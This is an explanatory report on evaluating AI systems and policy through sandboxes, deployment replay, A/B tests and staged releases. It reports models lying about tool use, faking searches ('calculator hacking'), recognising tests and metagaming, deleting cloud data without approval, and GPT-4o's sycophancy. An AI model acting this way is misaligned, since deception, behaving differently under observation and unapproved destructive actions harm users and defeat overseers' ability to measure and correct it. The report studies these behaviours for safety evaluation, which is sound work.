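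Combining the results is also a technical problem. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for passing evidence from individual tests up to those who can change the rules. If the Spanish authority measures a hiring tool by its error rate for women and the Dutch authority by how often recruiters overrule it, nobody can pool the two results. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues propose shared technical test environments that would assess properties such as accuracy and bias consistently and repeatably. This would make products easier to compare, though the tests would still miss whatever happens only when people use the system.

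### Live testing, prescription renewals and planned updates

Three programmes outside the EU emphasise different parts of the trial. The FCA set up AI Live Testing in 2025 for financial firms that already have an AI system ready to use. FCA staff work with the firm on how to evaluate and monitor the system while it serves real customers. The programme aims for a better shared understanding of how to judge AI in use, a result that is harder to measure than a fall in wrongly refused loans.

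The FCA does not require a bank in the programme to randomly assign loan applicants to the old system or the new one. Lessons from a few willing firms may help other firms monitor their systems, but without this or a similar comparison, those lessons cannot establish that customers ended up better off.

Utah's pilot of prescription renewals, which began in January 2026, relaxes the rule that a licensed professional has to approve each renewal. The state agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew certain medicines for patients with chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew medicines in that class without a physician approving each one first.

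This is staged release with a numerical threshold, so it is more definite than OpenAI's condition for widening access to Astra. The check also compares the system's decision with a physician's decision about the same patient. But a physician who sees the system's recommendation before deciding may go along with it, so agreement could overstate how often the two would have reached the same decision independently. Also, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors reliably. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none.

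The rate of agreement with physicians also doesn't measure whether the pilot improves patients' health. The pilot could benefit patients even if the system makes slightly more mistakes than physicians do, because some people stop taking their medicine while they wait for a renewal. Measuring that benefit would require comparing missed doses and hospital visits between patients in the pilot and similar patients who renew in the usual way.

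The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a different problem with medical software. Manufacturers can improve an AI model by retraining it, but a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes along with the device. According to its 2024 guidance for AI-enabled device software, a plan has three parts:

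- a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the performance each must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects lung nodules in scans, and plans to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of nodules in scans kept out of training, with no more false alarms than the old version. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission, but if it finds only 90%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

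Of the three programmes, this one comes closest to a proper experiment. The manufacturer compares the new version with the old one on identical scans, and must commit to a passing score before it sees the result. But the test measures how well the software reads scans, and patients may not benefit if doctors ignore its warnings or order needless biopsies. Outsiders can usually learn in outline what the FDA authorised, but the manufacturer keeps the test results for each later update in its own quality records. The method also suits narrow devices better than general chatbots, since someone must be able to describe the next change, and a sufficient test for it, in advance.

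### Whether a sandbox is an experiment at all

Ranchordas, drawing on earlier critics, doubts that sandboxes produce the evidence their supporters expect. The criteria for judging a product may miss its harmful effects on consumers or the wider market. Regulators can supervise only a few firms, and they choose them for being innovative and suitable, so the results may not apply to the rest of the industry. A product may also work well in the sandbox but fail outside it. For instance, a lending tool that is harmless at one small bank could exclude the same people from credit everywhere if every bank adopted it.

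Defenders can reply that a sandbox is meant to let a company find out what an unclear law requires, and to let officials see how a new technology works before they have to police it. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes find that the AI Act's sandboxes mainly provide such guidance. Spain, for example, launched a pilot sandbox in 2022, and its AI authority used the early experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The guidelines can help companies that never took part, and their value doesn't depend on a control group.

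The reply holds as long as nobody treats participation as evidence of safety. The AI Act makes that hard to avoid, because the bodies that check compliance must give favourable weight to the exit report. Investors and customers may do the same. A report that influences decisions about whether a product is fit for sale should meet the standard of evidence for that claim, and a record of helpful meetings is not enough to meet it.

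Ranchordas still supports sandboxes. She thinks evidence-based lawmaking is a better justification for them than promoting innovation. She accepts that no trial of a rule can match a laboratory experiment, but regards a well-designed trial, with criteria set in advance, as the second-best option. On that view, a sandbox that only gives advice is useful but does not serve its most important purpose, which is to provide evidence for lawmaking.

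### More capital for firms, and favourable sites for policies

Supporters of sandboxes often cite *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), a study of the FCA's original programme by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare how firms fared after entering with how firms that had not entered fared over the same period. Entry increased the capital firms raised by about 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

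The staggered entry makes this much better evidence than a simple comparison of firms inside and outside the sandbox, but the FCA chose whom to admit and may have recognised firms that were about to do well. The larger problem is that people may infer too much from the result. It covers firms' capital, survival and patents, but not whether customers lost money or bought something unsuitable. The economists attribute the result to lower uncertainty for investors and lower regulatory costs. A regulator's approval could reassure investors even if the product were harmful. The Regulatory Review reports that critics fear sandboxes will create a façade of legitimacy without addressing the wider risks.

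For trials of rules, the most extensive evidence comes from China, where for decades the central government has tried out policies in selected localities before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) collects data on these experiments since 1980. More than 80% of them took place in localities that were more economically developed than the country as a whole. This resembles the early-site bias in the Opower trials, but much of the bias in China came from political incentives, as officials at different levels of government had different interests in where a trial ran and how it turned out.

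Wang and Yang also found that local politicians put extra resources into making the experiments succeed, and that this effort did not continue when the policies went national. The central government did not fully account for either problem, so it learned the wrong lessons and the national policies suffered.

Suppose a pilot of a job-training scheme raises employment among participants by 6 percentage points, but two of those points come from the pilot cities' strong economies and one from extra staff the mayors assigned. The national effect would then be about 3 points. If the scheme is worth its cost only above 4 points, the government will expand a policy it should have dropped. Choosing the cities at random would deal with the first distortion but not the second, because a mayor in a randomly chosen city also wants the trial to go well. To deal with the second, the government would have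 to fix the pilot's staff and budget at a level it could afford everywhere.

AI sandboxes build in this extra effort because they offer companies close attention from the regulator. If the hiring company corrects a bias because an official noticed it in the third week, the exit report will describe a product improved with that official's help, whereas later companies will mostly assess themselves. A regulator could estimate the effect of this help by giving some participants the full programme and others only the written guidance that every company will receive, then comparing how well their products perform.

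## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations before release

A canary release or a sandbox trial has to expose some people to a system to show how it behaves. Replay avoids this by running a new model on recorded past interactions. OpenAI's small replay of its long-horizon model used only environments where the model had already misbehaved, so it couldn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI present a method for estimating that rate, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

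Conventional safety tests are poor at estimating how often a model will misbehave after release, because testers choose the prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the harassment prompts, but it produced disallowed harassment in about 0.07% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

### From old conversations to a forecast

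The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes a set of grading instructions, has a model grade the replies, and freezes the resulting rate as its forecast.
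5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to the replies that the new model gives real users.

X is the new model, Y is the old one, and c is a category of misbehaviour. The forecast rate, r_c(X→Y), is the share of X's replies to Y's old conversations that the grader places in category c. The realised rate, r_c(X), is the share of X's replies after release that the grader places in c. The researchers measure error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 when the true figure is 15 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, as is a forecast of 15 when the true figure is 10.

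The forecast estimates how the new model would have answered messages that the old model answered. A developer can give the same recorded message to both models, whereas the company with the filter on dose questions could not observe the same April both with and without the filter.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, spanning the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers analysed the earlier launches in hindsight, but for GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

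They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They didn't start looking at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but too late to inform the release.

### Large changes, small changes and last time's rate

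Some forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong. These are five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
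| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled. In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate implies about 3 cases and the actual rate about 70, a gap too large to be chance. Errors of this size are uncommon, since OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the launches. But a developer reading a forecast before release can't tell whether it has such a large error.

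In the most prominent result, replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a category of harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The cases were categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 at one of three launches. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the results as 92% and 54%.

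Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero and the researchers counted a tie as a wrong answer. That is defensible, because a tie gives no warning of a change, but without extremism replay was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7. Among the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9. Since nobody knows before release which changes will be large, the overall score of 20 out of 27 for replay and 16 for Challenging Prompts is a better guide to how far a developer should trust replay.

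Williams and colleagues had registered the claim that their forecasts would beat the simplest possible guess, that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. They found no support for it, a result The Decoder did not mention. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, under a scoring rule that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. The p-value was 0.66, where a value near zero would have supported the claim.

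They explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the simulation's own bias mattered most for those categories. For the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than a guess of "no change" in 8. This comparison favours replay, though, because it includes only categories for which "no change" was a bad guess.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three launches. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the realised rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

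The evidence was better for another registered claim, that replay would predict more accurately than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. Replay was closer in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not call this confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the rival estimates after seeing the outcomes. That correction and another, to a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate, both made their own method look worse, so the paper deserves some trust on this point.

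Replay can also reveal behaviour that the previous model never showed, which a forecast based on that model's rates cannot. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is one example, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of real traffic found none. That conclusion assumes the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

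### Unfaithful environments and changed conversations

A forecast can miss because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people say different things to the new model than they said to the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. For any category, the full error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

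The model is the same within each bracket. In the first, the source of the conversations is also the same and only the environment differs, while in the second only the conversations differ.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives 20, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 10. The simulation and the use of old conversations each halve the estimate, so the forecast is a quarter of the true rate. If the old conversations had given 40, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the true rate. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is faithful.

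For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its software, though it can't collect conversations with a model it hasn't released. It can at least replay the most recent conversations, which helps because rates also drift while a single model is in use.

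The environment is hardest to copy when a model acts through tools. With live tools, a replayed coding agent could delete real files or leak real data, causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers had another model make up each tool's response. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

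A judge model then saw a real ending and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would give. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. The figure later fell to 42% in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which used a newer model as the judge.

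Replaying coding sessions nevertheless gave a useful warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

### What one regenerated reply leaves out

Each replay of a chat stops after one reply, so nobody responds to what the new model wrote. For example, a user might become convinced over thirty messages that strangers are following him, while the old model gently disagrees each time. A more flattering model might have agreed at the second message, and the conversation would have gone much worse. But replay tests the flattering model only on the conversation that the old model's disagreement had steadied.

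Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, though a simulated user may not be swayed as a real one would be. One would expect this difference to matter for emotional reliance, which occurred at three times the forecast rate, but an unfaithful environment could also have caused that forecasting error.

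People also find new uses for a model when it gains new abilities. If a model becomes much better at reading contracts, people will bring it contracts, but few of the old conversations will involve them. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

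The sample also left out much existing use. It included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. A user planning a fraud may well prefer a Temporary Chat. The researchers measured the realised rates on the same filtered traffic, so a forecast could match those rates perfectly and still be wrong about the excluded use.

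A forecast may also differ from what reaches users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy, but this estimate left out the other safeguards around the model. Replay also can't measure behaviours too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

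### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer before release than after. Replay should reduce this problem because real users wrote the conversations.

Williams and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised when it was being tested. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

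| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It flagged replayed and real conversations as tests at nearly equal rates, which shows that replay looks no more like a test than ordinary use does. But nobody asked the detector to compare the two directly, so a model might still be able to tell them apart.

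Replay of agents has been less convincing. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and with Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, although a mix of models had produced those sessions, which makes the comparison with them imperfect. Astra also received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain this gap, because Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned it. Awareness that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning still might.

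The problem was worse in conventional tests of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of its samples at one of the model's higher reasoning settings. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### Public conversations as a substitute

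Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

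An outsider also lacks the model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. With errors this large, an outsider can tell that a failure is common but can seldom detect that its rate has doubled.

The averages hide a serious weakness in forecasts about agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents than in the rest. The WildChat conversations they used include almost no long tasks with tools. About two-thirds have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

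Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging which replies were misaligned. They acknowledge that this judge may have been "marking its own homework" and favouring OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### The developer as forecaster and grader

The same concern applies to the main study. OpenAI built the method, ran it on private data and chose what to publish. Its GPT-5 Thinking model also graded the replies both before and after release. If the grader misses half of all cases of some behaviour in both the replay and the real traffic, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but many of the graders depend on reading the chain of thought and would fail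 if models learned to keep their intentions out of it.

A public forecast is a check on a developer if someone later compares it with what happened. OpenAI made replay-based estimates for GPT-5.5 before release and published them when it launched the model in April 2026, warning that they sometimes contained significant biases. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. Keeping the old simulation running until the results were in would have avoided this. OpenAI says it will prioritise such comparisons in future system cards.

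## Randomised tests on live users

Replay can show what a new model would write to a user, but not what the user would do next. To learn that, a developer has to let real people use the new version, ideally in a randomised test, which software companies call an A/B test.

### Why chance assignment removes confounding

Take a safeguard such as a reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting. For each user i, let Y_i(1) be the outcome if that user gets the reminders and Y_i(0) the outcome if the same user doesn't. If the outcome is losing a night's sleep to the chatbot, each is 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them will ever happen. The average effect is

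τ = E[Y_i(1)] − E[Y_i(0)]

where E is the average over all the users in the test.

Now suppose the reminders are optional. Write T_i = 1 for users who switch them on and T_i = 0 for the rest. Comparing the two groups gives

E[Y_i(1) | T_i = 1] − E[Y_i(0) | T_i = 0] = E[Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) | T_i = 1] + { E[Y_i(0) | T_i = 1] − E[Y_i(0) | T_i = 0] }

The first term on the right is the effect of the reminders on people who chose them. The term in braces is the confounding, the difference that would exist between the groups even if nobody had reminders. For example, 8% of those who switch the reminders on might lose sleep without them and 6% with them, while 3% of other users lose sleep. The reminders lower the rate by 2 percentage points among the people who chose them, but without reminders those people's rate would be 5 points higher than other users'. Comparing the two groups therefore gives 6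 − 3 = +3 percentage points, which makes the reminders look harmful.

If a computer assigns the reminders at random, T_i is independent of each potential outcome, and the term in braces is zero on average. This holds even if lost sleep has causes that nobody at the company has thought of. The developer must analyse all users in their assigned groups, including those who switch the reminders off, because dropping them would make the comparison depend partly on users' choices.

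### How many users a test needs

The rarer the harm, the more users it takes to tell an effect from luck. If the harm occurs at rate p₁ without the safeguard and p₂ with it, the number of users needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α sets the significance level, the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For the usual 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84.

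To detect a fall from 5 to 4 harmful outcomes per 10,000 users:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.0005 × 0.9995 + 0.0004 × 0.9996 ≈ 0.0008996
- (0.0005 − 0.0004)² = 0.00000001
- n = 7.84 × 0.0008996 / 0.00000001 ≈ 705,000 users per arm

A test needs about 1.4 million users, split evenly between two arms, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful outcomes from 5 to 4 per 10,000. If the rate falls only to 4.5, the test needs about 6 million. If the developer's software detects only half the harmful outcomes, it will record the fall from 5 to 4 as a fall from 2.5 to 2, and the test will need about 2.8 million users instead of 1.4 million.

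These rates are realistic for ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations suggesting heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test would need about 235,000 users per arm to detect a one-fifth reduction in the first rate, and about 504,000 to detect the same reduction in the second. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a company with 20,000 users does not, and some harms are too rare for any A/B test to detect.

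### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A large, properly randomised test will still mislead a developer who measures the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

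The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for its answers during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

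The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. At this stage the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The main warning came from the experienced staff who try out each model by hand. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, though OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

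The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few testers had misgivings. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

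OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the A/B test result was false. The test measured whether users liked the model, and they did. Running it on ten times as many users would have made the company more confident in the same bad decision. The test was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it.

Later experiments support the view that approval is a poor measure of this harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 participants, those randomly assigned to the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with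 their real-world social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, but an A/B test based on ratings of the chatbot would have favoured the sycophantic version. Users may also be unable to report the problem if asked. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that they are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens.

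After the rollback, OpenAI changed its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B tests look good.
- It began adding evaluations of sycophancy to its launch checks, and undertook to improve its A/B tests.
- It planned an extra "alpha" phase for some launches, in which users who opt in give direct feedback.
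- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. That seems right for this launch, but it is harder to assess as a general rule because OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates "felt" off to someone and turned out fine. Of the changes, the sycophancy evaluations are probably the most useful, since they measure the harm itself. The alpha phase will mostly add opinions from volunteers.

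### When one user's outcome depends on another's version

Defining user i's potential outcomes as Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) assumes that the outcome depends only on the version that user receives. When it also depends on the versions other people receive, statisticians call this interference.

Suppose a developer tests a filter that blocks requests for help with scams, with 50 would-be scammers in each arm. The filter stops 30 in its arm, but 20 of those 30 borrow accounts from people in the unfiltered arm. The developer counts 20 scams in the filtered arm and 70 in the other, and concludes that the filter prevented 50. If everyone had the filter, there would be no unfiltered accounts to borrow, and scams would fall from 50 to 20 in each arm, a reduction of 30. Interference can also hide a benefit, as when a student who receives a warning about a drug dose passes it on to classmates whose version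 doesn't give the warning.

The standard remedy is cluster randomisation. The developer assigns whole groups, such as schools or workplaces, so that people who influence one another mostly get the same version. This costs sample size, because members of a group resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. The required number of users grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users in each cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 of how alike members of a cluster are. With workplaces of 100 users and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The test that needed 705,000 users per arm now needs about 2.1 million, in 21,000 workplaces.

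Randomising users in clusters works only if most of the influence between users stays inside each cluster. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that occur independently in each person, and are ill-suited to outcomes of a whole society, such as political polarisation. A developer could randomly assign chatbot users to receive more or less persuasive political answers and measure each person's opinions, but the test would not measure what happens when those users go on to argue with other people.

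### Looking at the results too early

The 5% significance level applies to a test that the developer analyses once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But companies can watch an A/B test on a dashboard every day. If the developer stops as soon as the difference becomes significant, each check is another chance of a false positive. For a filter with no effect, five equally spaced checks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of a false positive. Ten checks give about 19% and twenty give about 25%.

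Sequential tests correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. There are two classic versions, one by Stuart Pocock and one by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. For five looks, the p-value has to fall below these limits:

| Look | Users per arm, as share of plan | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
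| 2 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of a false positive | | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop a test early, but to keep 80% power, the maximum sample must be about 23% larger than in a test with a single look. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the maximum sample needs to be only about 3% larger, because they hardly ever allow a stop at the beginning. Other methods let the developer look at any moment, but require additional users.

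For safeguards, the stopping rule can require different strengths of evidence for benefit and harm. A developer should demand strong evidence that a filter works before announcing that it does and applying it to everyone, but can reasonably stop on much weaker evidence if the users in one arm seem to be coming to harm. It should write down both standards before the test starts. Tests that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect, because those that cross the threshold soonest are often those in which chance inflated the result.

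### Novelty, attachment and slow harms

A test can reach its required sample size in a day and still be too short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best randomised evidence on emotional reliance. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person one of five versions. All five used the same language model, but the researchers added a fixed pattern to its internal activity at different strengths, which made its manner range from cold and formal to relationship-seeking.

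In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as the relationship-seeking versions became less engaging to participants and the others more so. A developer who relied on a one-day test when considering a more reserved chatbot as a safeguard would have overestimated the long-run loss of appeal nearly threefold.

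Participants with the friendlier versions showed growing signs of attachment. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference widened. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship, by about 6 points, whereas a separate group who had only one conversation showed no significant effect a month later. The month of conversations with a friendlier chatbot had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

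Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version of the chatbot rather than a formal one, one more came to like it less while growing sadder at parting from it. This is their most worrying figure, but it is one of their weaker ones because it comes from a one-sided significance test with a p-value of 0.025, equivalent to a borderline 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the trial. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots found that the studies did not show true attachment or behavioural addiction.

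The participants were also recruited to a panel and assigned short sessions. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night because he has nobody else may respond differently, and a null result for average health is weak evidence about him. Comparing heavy with light users inside a trial doesn't solve this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people in which voice chatbots initially seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage diminished at high levels of use. The trial assigned voice chatbots at random, but participants determined how much they used them, so lonelier people may have talked more.

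A new version can also do badly at first because people miss the old one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 54,861 posts on Reddit forums around two chatbot updates. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% after ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 in August 2025, and from 13% to 38% after the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Nobody randomised the updates, and Reddit users select themselves, but many posts described losing someone. In an A/B test, existing users who receive the new version also lose the old one. A developer could separate the two effects by also testing new users, who have nothing to miss, and by keeping some users on each version for months.

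### What Facebook compared the chronological feed with

The most disputed randomised test on a live platform took place on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election. Facebook normally uses an algorithm to choose and order the posts in each user's feed. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed in reverse chronological order and left a comparison group on the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's owner, funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve it before publication. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues concluded in their abstract that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of phenomena such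 as rising polarisation.

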